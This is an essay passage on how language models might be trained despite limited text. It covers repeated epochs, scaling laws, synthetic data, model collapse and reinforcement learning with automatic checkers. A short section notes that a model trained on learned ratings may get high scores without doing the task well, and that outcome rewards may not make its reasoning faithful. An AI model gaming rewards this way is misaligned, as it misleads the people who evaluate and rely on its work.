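Library books are the easiest closed material to open to training. *Humane Ingenuity* argues for a library-run collection that universities, non-profits and small companies could use, since they must now either rely on shadowy sources or have a budget like Google's. Harvard has partly done this by releasing its public-domain volumes for non-commercial use. Using books still in copyright would require permission or a change in the law.

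### What nobody wrote down

In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins published a study of British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. The design was in print, but no laboratory got one working from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. These people passed on details that could have gone into a paper if anyone had realized they mattered, as well as skill that the builders themselves would have struggled to describe. Better manuals and interviews can capture the details, but scanning more paper won't capture either the details or the skill.

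Failed experiments are missing from the written record because writing them up takes time and earns little credit. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits (2014) studied 221 social-science experiments run through a single US programme, including those never written up. They found that researchers were about 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one. The data from that programme still existed, so somebody could write the missing papers. But if a chemist throws out a spoiled batch without making a note of it, the only way to find out what went wrong is to make the batch again.

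## How much more can a model learn from the same text?

Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens counts the same text about three times. That is fair only if a model learns nearly as much from its second and third pass through a text as from new text. Researchers call a full pass through a dataset an epoch.

After one pass through its training text, a model still has a lot to learn from it, because each adjustment to the parameters is small and later text partly undoes it. After training once on "The capital of Peru is Lima", the model may still give Lima a low probability, so it can learn more from the same sentence next time.

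In later epochs, the model also learns less useful things. A large model can memorize passages word for word, which lowers its loss on those passages but not on others. Researchers call this overfitting and detect it by testing the model on text held out of training. When a model overfits, its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on the held-out text levels off and then rises. The losses below are all for held-out text.

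### A formula for repeated text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, to find out how much repeated text is worth. Their formula is:

D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of epochs after the first. D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have done the same good, and it takes the place of D in the Chinchilla law. R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The fit put it at about 15, which makes each epoch worth roughly 6 per cent less than the one before. For four epochs, R is 3:

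1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7

Training on the same text for four epochs, or passes, teaches a model about as much as one pass through 3.7 times as much fresh text. Sixteen epochs are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much fresh text, and no number of epochs is equivalent to more than about 16 times as much. The sixteenth epoch takes as much computing as the first but teaches the model only 38 per cent as much.

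In the largest direct comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens. Its final loss was 0.5 per cent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion tokens. At this scale, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in the amount of training text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training a model of this size on 16 per cent less text would raise its loss by about the same amount.

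If R* is 15, training for just over three epochs gives Epoch AI's factor of three, and training for between five and six gives its cap of five. Halving the data term in the Chinchilla law would take either 6.7 times as much fresh text or about eight epochs on the same text. Even endless repetition would cut the term by less than two-thirds.

### When another epoch does harm

In this formula, an extra epoch can be useless but never harmful, whereas real models can get worse. In some of Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, such as those with 44 epochs, the model started getting worse midway through training. When they fitted the formula, they excluded most of the runs that overfitted.

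Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added the harm to the law. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The data term now counts a repeated token the same as a new one. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of extra epochs and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of distinct text grows. P is a fitted constant. A fuller version has exponents that make the penalty rise faster than the number of epochs.

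The published constants for the fuller version show how the two terms compete. The table is for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens:

| Epochs | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Eight epochs are better than four here, but sixteen are worse than either.

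The simplest penalty explains 95 per cent of the variation in loss across Lovelace and colleagues' runs with more than one epoch, compared with 58 per cent for the older formula. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) compares several formulas, and the best fit again comes from one with an overfitting penalty. The limit of 16 datasets also looks uncertain. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted R*, they got values from 7.8 on their own runs to 38.7 on the runs Muennighoff's team had published, so the limit could be anywhere from about 9 to 40.

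The two laws give different advice about how to spend computing. Lovelace and colleagues took 500 million distinct tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations, asked each law for the best model, and trained all of them:

| Law followed | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

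Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options, so lower is better. With half the computing, the three results were much closer, at 18.95, 18.65 and 18.48. The choice of law therefore matters most when computing is plentiful and text is scarce, the situation developers would face if the supply of text ran out.

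In 2023, Muennighoff's team recommended putting extra computing power into epochs more than into parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced their disagreement with this advice to the constants in the team's formula. The team had taken its Chinchilla constants from another group's runs, and these explained only 71 per cent of the variation among its own single-epoch runs. Constants fitted to the team's own runs explained 99 per cent, and with them the 2023 formula also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

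The most direct measurements are only a few weeks old. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training runs that repeated text with single-epoch runs of the same models, which let them measure the value of repetition without relying on a formula. The second epoch was worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as fresh text. For models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeated tokens fell to half after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten epochs.

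They also explained why earlier studies disagreed about how much repetition large models tolerate. With one billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the distinct text grew in proportion to the model, the best number for web text stayed at about four. So a larger model can tolerate as much repetition as a smaller one if it gets proportionally more distinct text.

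The order of repetition and the type of text also matter. Repeating each portion many times in a row did far more harm than going through the whole dataset and starting again, and code tolerated fewer passes than books. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) describes a further problem for developers who mix a small, excellent dataset into a much larger one. A short trial may go through the small dataset once, while the full run goes through it dozens of times, so the trial is a poor guide to the full run's results.

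Epoch AI's factor of three is fairly consistent with this evidence. Chai and Xiong found that repeated tokens lose half their value only after more than three epochs. A factor of 10 or 16 would require a better training method.

### Getting more from each epoch

The easiest improvement is to strengthen weight decay, which developers already use. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, which makes it harder for the model to memorize a single passage. Lovelace and colleagues raised the setting from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 and found that the overfitting penalty fell by about 70 per cent. With 250 million distinct tokens and 10^19 operations, perplexity dropped from 23.13 to 20.34. The stronger setting made single-epoch training worse at every budget, so it is worth using only when the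 text repeats enough.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text and compared them with a baseline that already used the best number of epochs. The largest models did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. With that setting, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the baseline would have with 2.1 times as much text.

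Combining models produced a larger gain. An ensemble is a group of models that start from different random parameters, train separately on the same text and average their predictions. Each model tends to learn somewhat different patterns. Training five models of 1.4 billion parameters this way, with strong weight decay, gave the same benefit as having 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size. Theory and small experiments in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) also support using ensembles, which can beat a single wider or deeper model with the same total number of parameters and tokens.

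Running an ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute as running one, but a developer can train a single small model on text that the ensemble generates. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into one model an eighth of the ensemble's total size, and it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain.

Diffusion language models learn by filling in missing text. During training, the program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. The program hides different tokens each time, so the model gets new problems from the same text in every epoch. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts R* at about 500 for these models. With 100 million distinct tokens, the best diffusion model trained for 500 epochs, while the best ordinary model trained for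 50. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model with half a billion distinct tokens did about as well as an ordinary one with 1.5 billion.

Much of that lead came from training the ordinary models with too little weight decay. Both teams used the usual value of 0.1. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with 100 million distinct tokens, that setting gave a loss of 3.60 for a diffusion model and 3.88 for an ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. (The comparison slightly understates diffusion's performance, because its figure is an upper limit on the true loss.) *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes most of the advantage to hiding tokens, and shows that ordinary models can match it by randomly dropping tokens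 and using weight decay.

Xu and colleagues then trained a model to predict the next token as usual, but also trained it on copies of the text with some of the earlier tokens hidden. When strong weight decay was already in use, adding these copies helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

Wu and colleagues trained sparse models, in which a large share of the parameters is zero at any moment and which ones are zero keeps changing. Setting half the parameters to zero raised R* from 4.4 to about 6.9. By the 2023 formula, that increase is equivalent to only 8 per cent more text at four epochs, but about 35 per cent more at sixteen.

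| Method | Measured or fitted gain | Largest model | Largest repeated dataset, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 2.1 times the text | 1.4 billion parameters | 1.6 billion |
| Strong weight decay and five models (Kim and colleagues) | 3.75 times | five of 1.4 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Diffusion (Ni and colleagues) | about 3 times, against ordinary models with weak weight decay | 8 billion | 10 billion |
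| Hidden tokens in ordinary training (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3 times, on top of strong weight decay | 1.4 billion | 400 million |
| Half the parameters set to zero (Wu and colleagues) | limit rises from 5.4 to 7.9 datasets | 7.7 billion | 2.6 billion |

Multiplying these gains together would overstate their combined effect, because most of the methods work by making memorization harder. A developer who has already reduced overfitting with one method therefore has less to gain from another.

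### Would the gains carry over to frontier models?

In Kim and colleagues' fits, the loss falls at almost the same rate for every training method as the dataset grows, so a method that is worth five times as much text at one size should be worth five times as much at any size. But they fitted this trend to just four dataset sizes, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and many of the points were extrapolations. Inkling's 45 trillion tokens are nearly 30,000 times the largest of these sizes.

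Developers of frontier models also have much less overfitting to prevent. Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters for every distinct token. Matching that ratio with 30 trillion distinct tokens would require a model with 210 trillion parameters. Training it for eight epochs would take about 3 × 10^29 operations, roughly 600 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. When developers overtrain a small model, they use hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter, and strong weight decay might well make that model worse.

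The methods should therefore help the largest general models only modestly until computing power has grown much more. They are already useful where text is scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one web collection for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian leaves about 100 million tokens, and the experiments covered datasets of that size. The methods are also useful for small collections such as a hospital's notes or the literature on one kind of battery.

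Kim and colleagues tried something similar with mathematics. They continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Part of this apparent saving in text comes from better settings, because the 73-billion-token run used its original settings, while training in smaller batches had already raised the 4-billion-token score from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent.

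A lower loss doesn't guarantee that a model knows more, either. Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model with one billion parameters for 480 epochs on one billion tokens. It scored about 56 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue, but only about 33 per cent on MMLU's exam questions, where guessing would get 25. The model's small size probably explains part of the low MMLU score, but repeating the same text also can't teach a model facts that the text doesn't contain.

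### How much language does a child need?

Children learn to speak from far less language than any leading model is trained on. Using day-long recordings of American families, Jill Gilkerson and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a young child hears around 12,000 words a day from adults. That is about 44 million words, or 55 million tokens, in ten years. The organizers of BabyLM, a contest to train models on child-sized datasets, allow 100 million words, or 125 million tokens, as an upper estimate for a 13-year-old. Qwen3's training set of 36 trillion tokens is nearly 300,000 times as large as that.

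This shows that fluent grammar and a good deal of everyday reasoning don't require trillions of words, at least for a human brain. It doesn't prove that models could learn from a tiny fraction of the text they use now, though people often take it that way. The experiments above used about as many words as a child learns from, and the best measured improvement was a factor of about four, so there could be a lot left to discover.

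The figure of 300,000 exaggerates the difference in efficiency, however, because the child and the model have learned different things. A 13-year-old typically speaks one or two languages and can't draft a contract, while a language model works in dozens of languages and knows facts about thousands of specialized subjects. No learning method could get facts such as the melting points of ten thousand compounds from ordinary family conversation, which doesn't contain them. The BabyLM results also support this, since on grammar tests the best models trained on 100 million words came close to models trained on trillions, although the first contest set no limit on epochs.

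Some researchers argue that children have a head start because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, a kind of pretraining that isn't included in the count of words a child hears. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, most of it unrelated to language, so it can't contain anything like a library's worth of text. It could still contain a much better way of learning than the one developers use, but nobody knows how to copy it.

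Children also see and touch what people are talking about, although sight can't be essential, because blind children learn to speak well too. Children also ask questions, try out sentences and get a response within seconds. A model in pretraining gets whatever text comes next, whether or not it is ready to learn something from it. If the child's advantage comes from asking questions and trying out sentences, a better training method for fixed text would give a model only part of that advantage.

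An experienced chemist is a closer comparison for the battery company. Somebody who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads about 220 million words in twenty years, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of Qwen3's training set. Some chemists who have read that much discover new materials. But they have also spent years making and measuring samples, so we can't tell from a word count how much of their skill came from reading.

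## Can models write useful training material for themselves?

Repeating the same text extends the supply only a few times over, so developers also train on synthetic data, which is material a model has written or rewritten. They can have a model rewrite existing documents, write new ones freely, or attempt problems whose answers a program can check. A rewritten document takes its facts from the original, while a model writing freely can only draw on what it has already learned. When a program checks the model's answers, it adds information about which ones are right, which the model may not have known.

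### Rewriting existing documents

A model trained on one wording of a fact often fails to recall it when asked about it in a different way. Rewriting puts the fact into several forms, such as an encyclopedia entry and a list of questions and answers.

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrase pages from C4, a filtered web dataset. They kept each passage under 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information from longer ones. A smaller model trained on a mixture of the originals and the paraphrases learned about three times faster than one trained on C4 alone, and averaged 49.4 per cent on eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.3 per cent. Nearly all of the two-point gain came from two tests, one of yes-or-no questions and one of common misconceptions. The abstract reports an improvement in perplexity of more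 than 10 per cent, but the main text reports about 50 per cent.

*BeyondWeb* (2025) is a paper from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. The company trained models with 8 billion parameters on web pages it had rewritten, and they averaged 63.7 per cent on 14 tests. Models trained on ordinary web pages averaged 56.6 per cent, and those trained on the best earlier synthetic dataset averaged 61.1 per cent. The models trained on rewritten pages matched the web-page model's final score after 23 billion tokens instead of 180 billion, which is the basis for the claim that training was 7.7 times faster. The rewritten pages came from a better collection than the ordinary pages used for comparison, so some of the gain probably came from the choice of pages.

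The company also ran a smaller test of what to do when text is short, training models with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion web tokens, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion different web tokens | 46.2% |
| Web text plus continuations written by a model | 46.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Using the same text twice lowered the score by only 0.7 points, which fits the evidence that a second epoch is nearly as good as fresh text. BeyondWeb beat even fresh text, so it must do more than add to the amount of text available. Its format probably explains part of the gain, because less than 2.7 per cent of web text is conversational, while the tests consist of questions. Another possible reason is that the model that wrote the text had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could pass on some of what it had learned. The DatologyAI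 team acknowledges that this transfer is a problem for the continuations.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, compared many recipes for rewriting web pages under the same conditions. Only one of eight older prompts produced data that clearly beat the best ordinary web dataset, though seven improved on the weaker dataset that the original pages came from. Turning pages into maths problems, tables, tutorials or lists of questions worked better. Using a rewriting model with more than about a billion parameters didn't help much, which suggests that the gains don't come mainly from the rewriting model's greater knowledge.

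Rewritten text works best when mixed with the originals. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) and found that models learned no faster from rewritten text alone than from web text. With large training sets, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The web text was unfiltered, however, which left plenty of room to improve on it.

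Rewriting also takes computing power that a developer could spend on more training. *RePro* (2025) compared a model trained with rewritten text to one that used the same total computing power for four passes through the best 28.8 billion tokens of the original text. The model trained with rewritten text did better in all five test categories.

### Can a model rewrite its own textbook?

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, created an artificial shortage by giving most of their models a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They trained a separate small model, the generator, to rewrite that text. They rewarded it for writing clearly, staying faithful to the source, and producing passages the main model could still learn from. Whenever the main model stopped improving, they updated the generator and had it rewrite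 the same documents again.

A model with 2 billion parameters averaged 58.6 per cent on nine tests when rewriting was used to extend 4 billion distinct tokens of text. Repeating the text without rewriting it gave 54.5 per cent, and training on only fresh text gave 57.8 per cent. In most of the experiments, rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much text as repetition. Fresh text gave better results than rewriting on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense.

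Before its training, only 35 per cent of the questions and answers the generator wrote were faithful to the source, and most of the rest had wrong or unsupported answers. Afterwards, 96 per cent were faithful.

Yu and Xiong then replaced the outside generator with a version of the main model itself. A model with 400 million parameters scored 49.8 per cent this way, compared with 50.3 per cent with the outside generator and 46.8 per cent with repetition. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a model that improves by rewriting its own training text. But it still relied on other models, trained on far more text, to judge whether the rewriting was clear and faithful.

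The gains are smaller if the goal is to predict ordinary web text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) started with 200 million tokens and a baseline that already used a well-chosen number of epochs and weight decay. Rewriting each document 32 times helped as much as having 1.48 times as much text, and the benefit had almost levelled off by then. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting explanations of how one piece leads to the next raised this to 1.8 times. I think these figures are a better guide than *BeyondWeb*'s to how far rewriting can extend the supply of text, because formatting the training data like a test can't inflate them.

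### Writing from scratch

In free generation, a developer gives a model a topic instead of a document. Kang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write textbook chapters based on keywords from the web. Training on these chapters alone was notably worse than training on web pages. But a mixture of one-third chapters and two-thirds web pages overtook web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, so the chapters were useful as a supplement.

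A small model can learn a lot from a larger one this way. It is harder to see how a model could keep improving from facts it has already learned, and repeated training on its own output can make it lose some of them. Researchers call this loss model collapse, and a bell curve shows how it happens.

Suppose a program draws 100 random numbers from a bell curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and so on. To fit each curve, it uses the average of the numbers as the centre and their average squared distance from that centre as the variance, a measure of spread. The numbers lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true centre, so the variance comes out 1 per cent too low on average. After 100 generations:

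0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The expected variance therefore falls to 37 per cent of the original. Most runs end below that, because a few unusually wide curves raise the average, and half end below about 13 per cent.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias, so the expected variance stays constant. The curve still collapses because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10 per cent fall followed by a 10 per cent rise leaves 99 per cent of the original. With this correction, half of all runs fall below about 36 per cent of their starting variance after 100 generations, and if the process continues, the variance shrinks towards zero with probability one.

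Larger samples slow this down a lot. With a million numbers per generation, the expected variance would fall by only 0.01 per cent in 100 generations, even without the correction. But rare facts can still be lost. If a model writes a fact once per training set on average, there is about a 37 per cent chance that the next training set won't contain it. Later models can't recover the fact if each trains only on the previous model's output.

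Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved the result for the corrected bell curve in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, and also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for each passage, and used those continuations to train the next generation. Perplexity on real articles started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations. When they included a random tenth of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance got only slightly worse.

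### How to avoid collapse

Developers normally keep their original text when they train a new model. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found no collapse when they trained each new model on the real data plus the output of all earlier models.

The bell curve shows why this works. If the program keeps the original 100 numbers, adds 100 new ones each generation and fits the curve to all of them, each new batch has less influence than the last, so the expected variance never falls below about 98 per cent of the original. But avoiding collapse doesn't make the added text useful. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes earlier work in which a model trained on accumulated synthetic data did worse than one trained only on the real data.

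People also mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict. One requires error to grow without limit, another requires variety to disappear, and a third requires only that extra data helps less than the usual scaling law predicts, as *Context Collapse* (2026) explains. A dataset can meet the third definition and still be worth using. Kang and colleagues saw signs of collapse in their textbook mixtures, even though one mixture beat web text alone. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that popular accounts have combined these separate findings into a single, exaggerated threat.

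King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), which announced a May 2026 paper in Physical Review Letters, reported that a single data point from the outside world could prevent collapse "in all cases". The mathematics is in a preprint by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), *Lost in Retraining*, which covers exponential families, a group of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. The researchers add a new outside point in every generation, not just one at the start. The preprint is also more cautious than the announcement, stating that how much outside data helps depends on the model and on where the data comes from.

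A model that avoids collapse in this sense can still be inaccurate. One of their examples is a model of random counts, such as the number of emails that arrive in an hour. If the true average is 10 and the model gets one real count per generation, their formula implies that its average keeps drifting around 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Even if the model also trains on millions of synthetic counts, its average is no more accurate than an estimate from two real counts.

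The result shows that a small, steady supply of real data can stop the worst outcome in simple models, but not how much real text a large language model needs. Jangjoo and colleagues point out that large neural networks have far more parameters than their theory assumes, and Roudi told Live Science that the next step was to test larger models. The Live Science article, *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, also reported that nobody had yet seen model collapse in a deployed system.

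### Attempts that a program can check

Developers can use a model's own output in mathematics and programming without having to trust it, because software can check it. In reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores them. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a version in which an attempt earns 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the program can run the model's solution against a set of tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists proofs and simulations as other things software can check.

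A common training method scores a model's attempts at the same problem and compares each score with the average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an equation and gets two right, for an average score of 0.25. In the simplest version, the right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write out a solution. But if all eight attempts fail, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

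Researchers agree that this training makes models much better at solving problems on the first attempt, but disagree about whether it teaches new abilities or makes models use abilities from pretraining more reliably.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

The main evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't teach models new abilities comes from a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, its pass@1 is 1 per cent, but its pass@256 is about 92 per cent. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models caught up when both had many attempts, and sometimes overtook them.

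This can happen when training helps with some problems at the expense of others. Here is an invented example with two problems:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

Training nearly triples the average success rate on a single attempt, but the model almost loses the ability to solve problem B. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary training rarely fixes this because the model fails every attempt at the problems that most need a new approach, so it learns nothing from them.

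Other experiments have produced new abilities, at least by this measure. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it had. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) invented functions for changing strings of letters and taught them to a model, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations of two. It then solved longer combinations that it hadn't practised. Because the functions were new, the model couldn't have copied the combinations from its pretraining text.

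*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) connects the two sets of results by proposing that reinforcement learning improves the individual steps a model can already sometimes do, which makes long solutions possible. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90 per cent, that rises to about 12 per cent of attempts. The base model could already do every step some of the time, but 256 attempts would almost never include a complete solution.

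Pass@k can also make a base model look more capable than it is. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test for these models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have about a 23 per cent chance of including the right one. A correct answer also shows little about the reasoning that led to it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding right answers doesn't guarantee that a model's written reasoning can be checked or that its answers depend on that reasoning.

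The most recent work narrows the disagreement without ending it. According to the June 2026 paper on curriculum reinforcement learning, choosing the order of the training problems can extend what a model can solve. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* examined a single trained model on hard competition problems by intervening in its base model's solutions. In its subtitle, it attributes the gain to "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". If that holds for other models, reinforcement learning changes a small part of each solution, but success depends on that part.

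I think the evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes good solutions more likely, and that it can reduce variety. But with the right problems, it can also combine existing skills into solutions the base model would practically never find. Neither finding shows that a model can learn an unrecorded fact about the world this way, and whether computation can create information is a separate question.

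### When there is no automatic checker

*Agentic Large Language Models* links the success of this training partly to its focus on fields where rewards are easy to verify. No program can reliably score a legal strategy, a history essay or advice to a patient with three illnesses. Developers can use human ratings, or train another model to imitate them, but the model being trained may then learn to get high ratings without doing the task well.

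When Yu and Xiong removed the reward for faithfulness and kept the other two, their generator's paraphrases strayed further from the sources than the untrained version's did. The benefit of the rewritten text fell from 5.2 times that of repetition to 2.1 times. They could correct the problem because they had the source documents to compare with, but a judge of new scientific ideas has no source document to check against.

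Even where a checker exists, rewards become especially rare when a field or its style of reasoning is new to the model, as *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Developers can start with easier problems, but somebody has to supply those problems and a way to check the answers.

The battery company's checker would be a laboratory. Eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems require 80,000 checks. A computer can compare that many numerical answers almost instantly, but a laboratory that made and measured ten samples a day would take about 22 years.

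## What can be worked out by computation alone?

Laboratory checks are slow, so developers want to replace as many as they can with calculation. The standard mathematical objection is that processing data can't add information to it.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose the battery company wants to know whether a compound conducts lithium well, and the chances are even before any test. Call the true answer X. An instrument gives a reading, Y, which is right 90 per cent of the time. A program then uses only that reading to produce a report, Z.

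Information theory measures what one thing reveals about another by their mutual information. I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, counted in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The company starts with one bit of uncertainty, and the reading removes 0.53 of it. The data processing inequality is:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

If a program computes Z from Y alone, Z contains no more information about X than Y does. Suppose X is a compound, Y is a reading taken from it, and Z is a report computed from the reading. Someone who has the reading learns nothing more about the compound from the report. The reading and report together therefore contain exactly as much information about the compound as the reading alone, and the report by itself can't contain more than the two together.

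So even a perfect program can't produce a report that contains more than 0.53 bits of information. A faulty program that reverses the answer one time in ten produces a report that is right 82 per cent of the time and contains 0.32 bits. A second, independent measurement can do better than any program. If it agrees with the first, the odds that they are right rise from 9:1 to 81:1.

The same limit applies to synthetic data, which can't contain more information about the world than the documents a model rewrites and the text it trained on.

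But the inequality doesn't account for how much computation is needed. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, and only one pair works. Finding that pair provides zero bits of information, but it still takes computation. Trying the primes in order takes 22 failures before 83 works. It is quicker to notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Internet encryption uses 617-digit products of two primes. Their factors are just as fixed, but no known method could find them on an ordinary computer in a human lifetime.

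### Separating structure from noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of information that takes the cost into account. They consider an observer who can only run programs that finish within a time limit, T, and who wants to describe a dataset, X, in as few bits as possible. The description consists of a program, P, that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, and the extra bits that pick out the actual one. The best program, P*, is the one that minimizes the total:

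|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of extra bits, which is a model's loss added up over the whole dataset. The length of P* is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that this observer can learn from the data. The extra bits that remain with P* are the time-bounded entropy, which looks like noise to the observer.

A dataset that repeats 0101 has almost no epiplexity or noise, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Random digits have a lot of noise but almost no epiplexity, since no program can do better than treating every digit as equally likely. English text has high epiplexity, because predicting it well takes a long program that captures grammar, facts and the habits of writers.

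What can be worked out by computation alone depends on the observer's computing power. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that can stretch a secret 256-bit number into gigabytes of digits. An observer with unlimited time could try every possible secret number and find that the gigabytes contain only 256 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues proved that for an observer with realistic limits, nearly all of a secure generator's output counts as noise rather than structure.

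Computation can create learnable structure too. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from the current colours of the cell and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | Pattern | Learnable structure | Noise |
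|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats | Little | Little |
| 30 | Looks random | Almost none | The maximum |
| 54 | Partly ordered | A lot | A moderate amount |

The three rules are equally short and the researchers used the same amount of computing on each, so a developer can't create useful training data just by running more calculations. Finzi and colleagues suggest avoiding calculations that are easy to reverse, such as rule 15. But a calculation can be hard to reverse and still not produce useful data, as rule 30 shows.

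These experiments address the first of three apparent paradoxes in the paper, that a fixed calculation can't increase information, yet people learn from the results. The second concerns the order of data, which in classical information theory doesn't change how much information a dataset contains. The researchers trained one model on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and another on the same games with the position first. The model given the position first had to work out how the pieces could have got there. It predicted the games less accurately but learned more structure. After further training, it did as well as the other model at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

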